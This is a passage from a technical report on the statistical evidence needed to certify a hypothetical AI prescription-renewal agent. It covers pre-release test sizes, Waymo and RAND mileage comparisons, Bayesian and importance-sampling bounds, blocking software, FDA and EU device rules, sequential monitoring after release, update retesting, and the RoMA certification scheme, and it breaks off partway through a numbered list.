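Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours is

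t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. After such a short test, an assessor can conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they more or less believed it would before the test.

The aviation target is not excessive, however. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one critical failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

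According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level but recognizes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability through such testing is very difficult.

Agents have one advantage over flight software, because they can be tested much faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. The renewal agent is more like this system than like an autopilot, because each patient makes only occasional requests and the developer can run many copies at once. If an episode takes a minute, 1,000 copies can complete 3 million episodes in about two days.

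But someone still has to judge the answers, which accounts for the 125 years of clinician time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make this point about software in general in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts now are whether the test setup is sound and whether the answers are judged reliably. They also deny having proposed a universal numerical limit on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developer can afford.

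### Miles and self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, is the best-known version of this argument for self-driving cars. It calculates how many miles a fleet must drive to show, with 95% confidence, how its safety compares with that of human drivers. The American rates it uses for comparison are 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

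| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles.

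Robotaxis have since driven a large part of that distance. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on comparable streets. There were about 3 of these more serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark. If that benchmark is treated as exact, the upper confidence bound on 3 crashes is 7.8, still 87% below the benchmark. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. This is strong evidence about serious crashes on the streets where Waymo operates.

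The evidence about deaths is weaker, because Waymo's most severe category combines them with serious injuries. If nobody had died, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the national human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report. With one death, it would be 1.75. The comparison with the national rate is also rough, since that rate includes rural roads and freeways.

A good average also does not rule out a specific dangerous weakness. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the state called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard". Waymo's crash comparison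 excludes freeways from its human benchmark, so the low crash rates do not contradict the state's decision.

Before release, Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough using a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by test results, rather than the mileage. The mileage later serves as a check on that decision. A regulator deciding on a first release would not have had it.

### Counting more common failures

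Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an email reply to the RAND report. Crashes are common enough to count, and a car that crashes less should also kill fewer people, because seat belts and airbags will still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied that the cars must face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

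The method also assumes that a similar share of crashes is severe for the autonomous system and for human drivers. In Waymo's data, about 6% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers were serious or fatal, compared with less than 2% of Waymo's own, so the assumption would have understated the benefit. For another system, it could understate the harm. A medical agent, for example, might make fewer mistakes than clinicians but more serious ones.

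### Adding prior evidence

Developers have reasons to think a driverless car is safe before they put it on the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later email discussion, one researcher describes reworking the RAND problem to ask how much confidence driving adds to what developers already have.

Conservative Bayesian inference answers this question with as few assumptions about the prior as possible. The assessor states one belief, that the failure rate is at or below a very low value ε with probability θ. The method then considers every prior consistent with that belief and uses the one least favorable to the developer. When n cases produce no failures, that worst prior puts probability θ exactly on ε and the rest just above the claimed limit, p. The confidence that the true rate is within the limit is then

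θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The next table shows the cases needed for 95% confidence in a limit of 1 in 1 million, when ε is 1 in 10 million:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10 million | Failure-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 94% | 210,000 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is 50% confident before testing needs slightly more cases than the rule of three requires. An assessor who is already 94% confident needs far fewer, but had almost all of the final confidence before the test.

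The weak point is therefore the source of the prior. A developer might cite earlier products built with the same methods. Littlewood and Strigini show that if ten out of ten comparable products achieved the very low failure rate, an assessor who started from ignorance could be only about 92% confident that the next one will too. Developers can seldom demonstrate that their earlier products achieved such a rate. For agents built on language models, even 90% prior confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10 million would be hard to defend.

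### Testing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling concentrates testing on the cases most likely to cause harm, then corrects for this by weighting each case by its frequency in ordinary use divided by its frequency in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the total number of test cases.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 renewal requests involves a drug combination that could quickly kill the patient. If the agent is tested on 2,995 such requests and stops them all, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. At that miss rate, the agent wrongly approves a potentially lethal combination in fewer than 1 in 10 million requests overall. Showing this with ordinary requests would take 30 million of them.

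This approach requires far fewer tests, and developers should use it where they can. But finding 2,995 real requests of this kind would mean searching through about 30 million ordinary ones, so the developer would have to write most of them. If the written requests describe the interaction more clearly than real patients do, the bound will be too optimistic. The assumed frequency of such requests could also be wrong, and if they are ten times as common as assumed, there will be ten times as many deaths.

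Engineers can often test a bridge above its normal load and infer that it will hold under a lighter one. They cannot make the same inference about software because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, it fails on specific and often unexpected combinations of events, not simply when some measurable stress gets too high. An agent that handles 2,995 lethal combinations could still fail on a harmless-looking request with an unusual date format, and importance sampling provides no evidence about a hazard that the test never includes.

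### Extrapolating from near misses

If every episode has a risk score, the developer can study near misses and extrapolate to failures that have not yet happened. Extreme value theory supplies a formula. Above a high threshold u, the scores of many systems follow approximately a generalized Pareto distribution, so the probability of exceeding a still higher level x is

P(score > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

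Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. Both come from the observed scores above u.

Take 100,000 episodes in which 1,000 scores exceed a threshold of 5, and suppose that a score of 14 means serious harm. With σ = 1, the estimates are:

| Shape, ξ | Estimated rate of serious harm |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 in 16 million |
| 0 (the exponential limit) | 1 in 810,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 170,000 |

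With 1,000 scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.03, which is too large to distinguish these three values reliably. The estimates still differ by a factor of more than 90.

A larger sample would narrow the range, but the risk score must also rise before every kind of serious failure. If the agent opens the wrong patient's record and finds no interacting drugs, the score could be very low. Butler and Finelli warn more generally that a model that is accurate for moderately reliable software may not be for ultra-reliable software, and nobody can run the experiment that would check this.

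Extrapolation is useful for deciding which near misses to investigate. It is poor evidence for a certificate.

### Weighting failures by severity

Conformal risk control and risk-controlling prediction sets, described earlier, can weight a death much more heavily than a delay, but this weighting does not reduce the amount of data needed.

Suppose the developer assigns a loss of 1 to an unnecessary referral and 100,000 to a death, and wants an average loss of at most 1 per request. Under the conformal risk control formula, the largest possible loss divided by n + 1 must not exceed this limit, where n is the number of calibration cases. The developer therefore needs at least 99,999 cases, even if none of them produces a loss. To have 95% confidence about one particular agent, the developer needs about 300,000 loss-free cases by the rule of three.

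Capping the loss at 1,000 would reduce the 99,999 to 999, but it would also treat a death as a hundred times less serious. Choosing the weights also involves a moral judgment. With the uncapped weights, an agent that avoids 100,000 unnecessary referrals can cause one extra death and keep the same average loss. A regulator should see that tradeoff stated openly before accepting the bound.

### Blocking the worst outcomes with ordinary software

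The most convincing reply is to prevent the agent from causing the worst outcomes. A short program between the agent and the pharmacy could reject any dose above a fixed maximum, any known lethal drug combination and any prescription whose patient identifier does not match the request. UpDoc's fixed dosing rules follow the same principle.

*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a suitable architecture can make the assurance calculation simple. In their work, a complex channel operates alongside a much simpler one that may be free of faults. A dangerous failure requires the complex channel to fail and the simple channel to contain a fault, so its probability is at most

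(probability that the complex channel fails) × (probability that the simple channel is faulty)

The renewal agent wrongly approves 1 in 400 requests. If an assessor believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the blocking program has any relevant fault, multiplying the two gives 1 in 400,000. Testing can support the first number, and proof and inspection can support the second. However, the product describes the assessor's uncertainty, not how often patients will be harmed. If the program does have a fault, it might let through every wrong approval, which is 1 in 400 requests.

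Developers have to plan for verification and reliability analysis from the start. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is practical only for systems whose design suits it, and that reliability analysis needs few interacting components with simple failure behavior. A separate program that blocks actions using a hundred rules meets these conditions much better than a language model given the same rules in its instructions.

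Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. The program may correctly check every drug in the record while the patient takes another one bought without a prescription. It will also stop some combinations that a specialist chose deliberately, which lowers its specificity. Rules can block only outcomes that somebody can define in advance. A dose limit is easy to program, but it is hard to write a rule against falsely reassuring a patient with early signs of bleeding.

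### How device regulators treat rare harms

Medical device regulators rarely ask for a statistical bound on very rare harms before release. They expect manufacturers to analyze hazards, control them in the design and report harm once the product is in use.

Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard, the manufacturer lists the hazards and traces the sequences of events that could turn each one into harm. It estimates the severity and probability of that harm, often calculating the probability by multiplying the chance that a hazardous situation occurs by the chance that the situation injures someone. It then reduces the risk, first by making the design safer, next by adding protective measures and last by giving users warnings or training. Finally, it verifies that the controls work, judges the remaining risk and keeps collecting information after release.

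If a manufacturer cannot estimate a probability, the standard requires it to list the possible consequences and use those to decide on controls. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, goes further by requiring manufacturers to assume, when they assign software to a safety class, that it will fail. Design controls then require the manufacturer to write each safety measure as a requirement and verify that the finished product meets it.

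The IDx-DR study shows why regulators work this way. A harm that occurred in none of its 819 analyzed patients could still affect up to 1 in 270 patients. The study was too small to bound the rate of a rare harm, so the FDA relied instead on the slow course of the disease and on repeat screening.

This approach is reasonable for agents too, but its weakness is that the list of hazards will be incomplete. Engineers can list most of the ways an insulin pump can fail, but a language model with access to a patient's record and a pharmacy system can do harm in far more ways, some of which nobody will think of until they happen.

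### What a trial of the renewal agent could bound

A hypothetical trial has 10,000 ordinary requests, of which 500 are unsafe. The limits below are examples of what a regulator might demand, and the case numbers are the minimums if no failures occur.

| Harm | Limit | Cases needed | Main source of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops a safe request | 20% of safe requests | 14 safe requests | The trial |
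| The agent approves an unsafe request | 10% of unsafe requests | 29 unsafe requests | The trial |
| A wrong approval causes serious bleeding | 1 in 20,000 requests | 60,000 requests with follow-up | The trial combined with medical data |
| A wrong approval causes a death | 1 in 1 million requests | 3.0 million requests with follow-up | Blocking rules and reports after release |
| The agent prescribes ten times the right dose | 1 in 1 million requests | 3.0 million requests | A dose limit in ordinary software |
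| The agent prescribes for the wrong patient | 1 in 1 million requests | 3.0 million requests | An identity check in ordinary software |
| A faulty update causes mass wrong approvals | 1 in 100 updates | 299 updates | Automatic shutdown |

The trial can easily bound the first two harms, even with a realistic number of failures. Serious bleeding is harder to bound. If the agent wrongly approves 25 requests and 1 in 100 wrong approvals leads to a serious bleed, the expected number of bleeds in the trial is 0.25, and there is a 78% chance of seeing none. Patients on blood thinners also sometimes bleed when their prescription is correct, so the developer would need a comparison group to detect the extra bleeds caused by wrong approvals.

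Splitting the harm into stages, as hazard analysis does, gives a usable figure. If the agent wrongly approves 25 of 500 unsafe requests, the upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 6.9%. Multiplying this by the share of requests that are unsafe (5%) and the chance that a wrongly approved one causes a bleed (1 in 100) gives about one bleed per 29,000 requests, which is within the limit. This assumes that the unsafe requests the agent approves are no more dangerous than the ones it catches. If they are five times as likely to cause a bleed, the figure becomes about one per 5,800 and the agent fails.

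The same calculation could estimate deaths, but the estimate would depend on another assumed probability and on doctors treating the bleed in time. A regulator should trust the blocking rules more.

The risk from faulty updates is the hardest to bound because the errors they cause are not independent. If an update to the drug database deletes a class of interactions, the agent may approve thousands of unsafe requests in a day. A trial on one version of the database provides almost no information about this risk, however many patients take part, and testing 299 weekly updates would take nearly six years. The developer would do better to write software that halts approvals when the share of stopped requests suddenly drops.

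## Keeping the evidence valid after release

An automatic shutdown can catch a sudden fault, but an agent can also get worse slowly, and its underlying model can change without anyone at the clinic noticing. A bound computed before release describes the agent and its requests at that time. To keep relying on the bound, the developer has to notice when failures become more common and decide how much testing to repeat after each update.

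### What device law requires after release

US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. They usually have 30 days, or 5 if they must act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Hospitals and importers must also report some events, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily.

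The FDA can also order a manufacturer to conduct surveillance of a device after release, under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. One ground is that the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, which is probably true of an agent that renews prescriptions for blood thinners. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan, and the surveillance can generally last up to three years.

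The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a surveillance plan for every device. For the two highest risk classes, the manufacturer must also update a periodic safety report at least once a year. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, and deaths within 10. They must file a trend report if less serious incidents show a statistically significant increase, and the surveillance plan must explain in advance how they will detect such an increase. This trend requirement is the closest device law comes to requiring the kind of statistical monitor described below.

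### The record for AI devices

Recalls of AI medical devices are uncommon but often come early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices, and most involved diagnostic or measurement errors.

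Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this link look less certain. It reports recalls of 43 out of 903 devices, with a median time to recall of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. But after adjustment for other characteristics, devices with missing information about such studies had 1.39 times the recall risk, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no difference.

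*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for comparable devices without AI. The lower rates could mean AI devices are safer, or that people are less likely to recognize their failures.

The FDA's adverse event database cannot settle the question. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, an instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose app, accounted for 594 of the reports. No report gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Two reports were classified as deaths, and neither attributed the death to the device.

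The database also does not record how often each device was used, so the reports lack a denominator. A product with 300 reports could be more dangerous than one with 3, or it could have more users and a manufacturer that reports problems more diligently. *From model failure to system harm* likewise concludes that such reports cannot provide a reliable rate of harm. The FDA planned to replace the database with a new system, AEMS, in May 2026, but new software alone will not supply the missing usage data.

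### Why agents are harder to monitor

Suppose the renewal agent wrongly approves a blood thinner, and ten days later the patient arrives at a hospital with bleeding. The staff will probably record a drug interaction and may not know that software approved the renewal. If 1 in 100 wrong approvals leads to a serious bleed, as assumed earlier, and staff trace 1 in 10 of those bleeds to the agent, the FDA receives one report for every 1,000 wrong approvals.

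Most wrong approvals do no visible harm, so nobody labels them as failures. Wrong refusals also go unlabeled, because the patient gets the prescription elsewhere. Clinicians see the requests the agent refers to them, but they can't learn anything from them about the requests it approved.

The developer can fix this by having clinicians label a random sample of all requests without seeing the agent's decisions. Sampled review by clinicians is one of three monitoring methods in the FDA's 2026 discussion paper, according to Crowell & Moring. The others are repeating the pre-release benchmark tests and watching for drift in the inputs, the data environment or the model.

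### A test that the developer can check at any time

Once the labels start to arrive, the developer has to decide how often to test them. A standard test with a 5% error rate, applied to each month's new cases, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if the agent never changes. Testing once a year avoids this, but a serious problem could go unnoticed for months.

A sequential test allows the developer to look after every case. The simplest version works like a bet that the failure rate has risen from 1% to 2%. The developer starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each labelled case:

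- After a failure, multiply by 0.02 / 0.01 = 2.
- After a success, multiply by 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99.

If the failure rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. The running total is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim under test is true. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the claim is true. The developer can therefore check it continuously and raise an alarm at 20. Eight failures in the first 200 cases would bring the total to about 36 and trigger the alarm, but seven would bring it only to 18.

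If the failure rate really has doubled to 2%, the logarithm of the total grows on average by

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.99) = 0.0039 per case

Reaching ln 20 (about 3.0) would therefore take about 765 labelled cases on average, but the last failure usually pushes the total somewhat past 20, which raises the true average to about 830. Roughly one time in ten, detection takes more than 1,700 cases.

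Now suppose the renewal agent handles 2,000 requests a week, and 1% of them go wrong in a way that reaches the pharmacy. Unsafe approvals make up a quarter of these failures, and the rest are errors such as a wrong dose. The failure rate then doubles to 2%. Using the simpler figure of 765 cases, the results are:

| Share of requests reviewed | Weeks until the alarm | Failures by then | Failures caused by the increase |
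|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 | 1,530 | 765 |
| 5% | 7.7 | 306 | 153 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 153 | 77 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 15 | 8 |

If 1 in 100 failures seriously injures a patient, a 5% review of requests would leave about three patients injured before the alarm, one or two of them because of the increase. With a 1% review, about 15 would be injured. At five minutes a case, the 5% review takes a clinician about eight hours a week, which is a small amount of time for the harm it prevents.

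If reviewers wait 90 days for each patient's outcome before labelling a case, the alarm comes about 13 weeks later and the agent makes another 520 errors in the meantime. Labelling from the patient's record is faster but misses problems that the record doesn't show.

Large changes are much easier to detect. A monitor designed for a jump from 1% to 5% needs about 90 cases, while one designed for a rise to 1.5% needs about 2,900. A developer who doesn't know how large the change will be can split the initial stake among several bets and add up their totals. Rare failures take longer to detect. By the same formula, detecting a doubling in unsafe approvals alone, from 0.25% to 0.5% of requests, would take about 3,100 cases, or 31 weeks at a 5% review rate.

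The bet's total also shrinks while the agent is working well. After 1,000 cases at a 1% failure rate, it has typically fallen to about 0.04, so detecting a later increase takes about twice as long. The usual remedy, known as CUSUM, is to reset the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Detection then takes about 580 cases on average, but the 5% lifetime limit on false alarms no longer applies, and a false alarm occurs about once every 6,700 labelled cases, or every 67 weeks with a 5% review. A regulator should ask whether the developer is quoting a lifetime limit or an average time between false alarms.

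### Detecting change without labels

A conformal martingale applies the same betting idea to requests that nobody has labelled. The developer chooses a score for how unusual each request is, such as the model's uncertainty about it. For each new request, the developer calculates p, the share of requests so far (including the new one) that are at least as unusual as the new one. If the requests are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

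One fair bet multiplies the total by 1/(2√p). An unusual request with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and the most ordinary request, with p = 1, halves it. As before, the total has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 if nothing has changed.

This monitor can use all 2,000 requests a week, but it detects changes in the requests, which may be harmless. A flu season could trigger it without making the agent less accurate. It can also miss a dangerous change. If researchers discover that two common drugs interact, some of the agent's approvals are now wrong even though the requests look the same. The monitor is therefore useful for deciding when to label more cases, but it can't replace the labels.

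### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the agent's threshold as labels arrive. After each case, it updates the permitted error rate α:

new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the answer set left out the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how quickly the method reacts. With a target miss rate of 5% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.475 percentage points, so the next sets are larger. Each set that includes the correct label raises α by 0.025 points.

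Over T cases, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most about 1/(γT), however the requests change, so they need not be exchangeable. With γ = 0.005, the difference is at most about 2 percentage points over 10,000 cases and about 20 points over 1,000.

The guarantee applies only to the long-run average miss rate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests come from a new clinic, evenly spaced among the others. The agent could miss on all 50 and get the other 950 right. The 19 correct sets after each miss would return α to its value before the miss, and the average miss rate would stay at 5%.

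The method also needs a label soon after every decision. If clinicians label only 100 requests a week, reaching 10,000 labelled cases takes almost two years, and the guarantee covers only the labelled cases. A threshold that keeps moving is also hard to reconcile with a certificate for a locked agent, so the regulator would have to approve the updating rule itself, including limits on how far the threshold may move.

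Gao, Wang and Yu, in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation*, applied the method to 50 AI agents, forecasting their quality scores from 18 signals collected hourly. The forecast intervals widened by 35% after new releases and then narrowed again. Coverage for individual agents averaged 80.4%, but it was below 72% or above 90% for a tenth of them. Widening the intervals after an update is sensible, but they cover a quality score, so they give no upper bound on how often an agent harms someone.

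### What a change control plan permits

In the US, a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. A predetermined change control plan, which the regulator authorizes in advance, lets a manufacturer make specified changes without one. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what risks they pose. The first plans appeared in 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress formally authorized them.

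The renewal agent's plan could allow the developer to recalibrate the threshold every quarter, as long as the lower bound on sensitivity stays above 90% in a fresh test. It could not allow the agent to diagnose new conditions, because changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. Similarly, the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the developer specified at the initial assessment do not count as one.

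Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received new software versions.

The law and the statistics can give different answers about whether an update voids the earlier evidence. Legally, a plan may permit the change. Statistically, the exact bound applies only to the version that the developer tested, and how much of it survives depends on what changed:

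| Change to the renewal agent | What remains valid | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter threshold, so that it approves fewer requests | The lower bound on sensitivity | Specificity |
| A looser threshold | The lower bound on specificity | Sensitivity |
| A corrected drug database | Results for decisions that stay the same | Decisions that change |
| A new drug on the list | Results for the old drugs | Safe and unsafe requests for the new drug |
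| A different underlying model | Very little without a comparison of the two versions | Everything |

A full retest would take one clinician about ten weeks of full-time work. The earlier plan for showing 90% sensitivity needs 239 unsafe requests, and finding that many means labelling about 4,780 ordinary requests at five minutes each.

The developer can often save most of this work by comparing the two versions. Suppose both versions process the same 10,000 requests, which neither has seen before, and reach different decisions on only 20. Clinicians label just those 20 and find 2 unsafe requests that the old version stopped and the new one approves. The upper 95% bound on such new failures is about 0.063% of all requests. If one request in twenty is unsafe, that is 1.3 percentage points of sensitivity, so the lower bound falls from 91.7% to 90.4%. The new version still meets the goal after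 20 labels instead of 4,780. (Since each of the two bounds may be wrong 5% of the time, the combined confidence is 90%.)

Like other tests on past records, this shortcut suits only an agent that decides from the record alone. If the agent can give different answers to the same record, those differences also add to the number of cases that clinicians must check.

### When the supplier changes the model

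A developer who rents a model from another company may not control when it changes. The FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract can require notice of changes and keep a fixed version available for some time. Innolitics recommends negotiating both early. The supplier will probably retire the fixed version eventually, so keeping it available mostly gives the developer time to test the next one.

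The FDA has also suggested a voluntary file in which suppliers could confidentially describe their models and commit to announcing updates. Device makers could refer to this file in their own submissions. The agency acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

Without reliable notice, the developer has to check for changes itself. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that manufacturers repeat a test every night to catch unannounced updates. This needs no new labels, because the correct answers are already known. But a nightly test of 300 requests would produce an average of 3 failures at a 1% failure rate and 6 at 2%. An alarm set at 7 failures would detect the doubling on a given night about 39% of the time, and running the same requests again the next night adds little information. Comparing the agent's answers with its own earlier answers is more sensitive,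 since a new model will usually change some decisions even if its failure rate stays the same.

A change control plan can specify the tests that any replacement model must pass before patients use it, even though nobody can describe the supplier's next model in advance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls, from internal records kept by the manufacturer to FDA authorization before a change takes effect. Replacing the renewal agent's underlying model belongs near the strict end of this range.

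### Reusing one test set

If the supplier releases four models a year, four full retests would take a clinician about 40 weeks. Developers will therefore want to reuse the labelled requests. Each reuse weakens the bound, just as trying many versions before release does.

If the developer commits in advance to testing ten versions, a Bonferroni correction accounts for the repeated testing by setting the error rate of each test at 0.5%. A version that stops 190 of 200 unsafe requests then has a lower bound of 89.6% on sensitivity, down from 91.7% without the correction, so it no longer meets the 90% goal.

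In practice, the developer changes each version after seeing how the last one performed. Even if the tester reveals only "pass" or "fail", the second version can depend on one result, the third on two, and so on. Over ten rounds, the developer could submit any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different versions. Correcting for all of them lowers the bound to about 86%. If the tester reveals exact scores or individual mistakes, the number of possible versions is far larger and this correction soon becomes useless.

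Regular benchmarking after release, the first of the FDA's monitoring methods, has the same weakness if the test set never changes. An outside organization could keep the test cases secret and replace some before each round. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could maintain such datasets. That seems well worth doing, because a regulator cannot easily tell how many times a developer has privately tried a test.

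### Less evidence before release, more after it

Innolitics strongly supports the idea, raised in the FDA's 2026 paper, of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release covers only one version in one population, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also points out that early studies can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Innolitics has a commercial interest, but its argument about unpredictable failures is sound.

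Monitoring can also make up for less testing before release if the agent fails often, but it is slow to detect lower failure rates. Passing 299 test requests without a failure rules out a failure rate of 1% or more, while passing 59 rules out only 5% or more. Suppose the developer runs the shorter test and the true rate is just under 5%. A monitor designed for that rate needs about 90 labelled cases to raise an alarm. If reviewers label 5% of requests, the alarm comes within about a week, by which time the agent has failed about 90 times. But if the true rate is 2%, the alarm takes about eight weeks, and at 1.5% it takes more than half a year.

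Existing devices give reason for caution. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures, because many recalls come in the first year. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that most cleared devices still have no linked prospective evaluation of outcomes that matter to patients. Evidence missing at release may therefore stay missing. A company already earning money from a device has less reason to finish a study that might lead to its withdrawal. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to provide updates.

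The FDA has also been reluctant to make this trade in the past. According to Lenz, the new monitoring requirements might need additional legal powers, unlike the proposed tests before release.

Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. This is better than early clearance with no expiry, because a company that doesn't finish its study loses its clearance. The authorization should also specify the share of requests that clinicians review and the result that would require stopping the agent. Even so, clearing a device before confirmatory data exist makes more sense when its errors cause slow, reversible harm than when it renews prescriptions for blood thinners.

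Reviewing every decision at first would reduce the risk. Under Utah's draft agreement, physicians would check the first 250 patients' renewals before they are issued. If the physicians found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.2%. The developer would get realistic evidence from ordinary requests, but physicians would have to spend time on the reviews.

### The federal TEMPO pilot

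The FDA already allows a limited form of the trade in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts selected devices from premarket authorization. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of these devices for their uses in the pilot. The agency named the first participant, the glucose monitoring company Dexcom, in July 2026, and the pilot had four participants by August, according to MedTech Dive.

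FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* limits the pilot to devices that accompany clinician-supervised outpatient care and do not present a potential for serious risk. Companies can offer these devices only within a particular Medicare payment model. The FDA suggests that candidates propose performance goals, a statistical analysis plan and regular interim reports, and it expects participants to eventually apply for authorization. According to Hogan Lovells, patients must give "enhanced consent" after learning that the device is part of an FDA pilot.

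Cadence is the participant most like the renewal agent. Its software helps physicians and nurses adjust blood pressure medication. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* reports that the software uses generative AI, but clinicians still manage the medication. An agent that renewed blood thinners by itself would probably fail both the supervision and the risk conditions.

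The FDA gives six months as an example of a reporting interval for participants. If an agent handled 2,000 requests a week and its failure rate doubled from 1% to 2% just after a report, it would fail 520 more times before the next one. A participant that reviewed 5% of requests with a sequential test would usually detect the increase within two or three months, so the reporting plan should require it to notify the FDA as soon as it does.

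## Checking two published certification schemes step by step

Monitoring after release can confirm or refute a developer's claim only if the claim was clear. Two proposals published in 2026 offer complete procedures for producing a clear claim. An assessor would ask what each scheme claims, which cases the claim covers, what assumptions it relies on, what confidence level it has, and what data it is based on.

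### Levy and Perl's two stages

In the scheme that Levy and Perl published in April 2026, a public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations the system must withstand, such as changes in phrasing or noise in a camera image. The developer then uses a sampling tool called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure probability. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the acceptable level. The tool needs the system's answers and confidence scores, but no access to its internal workings.

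RoMA tests only inputs that the system already handles correctly and estimates how often small random changes would make it answer wrongly. Suppose the renewal agent misses 5% of unsafe requests however patients word them, and rewording makes it miss 1% of the others. RoMA would measure only the 1%, although the agent misses nearly 6% of unsafe requests in total, so the agent's developer would still need an ordinary sensitivity study. RoMA also excludes deliberate attacks.

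### How RoMA estimates a failure rate

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe the calculation for an image classifier. For one unsafe request that the renewal agent correctly stops, it would run as follows:

1. The developer creates 1,000 random variations of the request, within the authority's limits.
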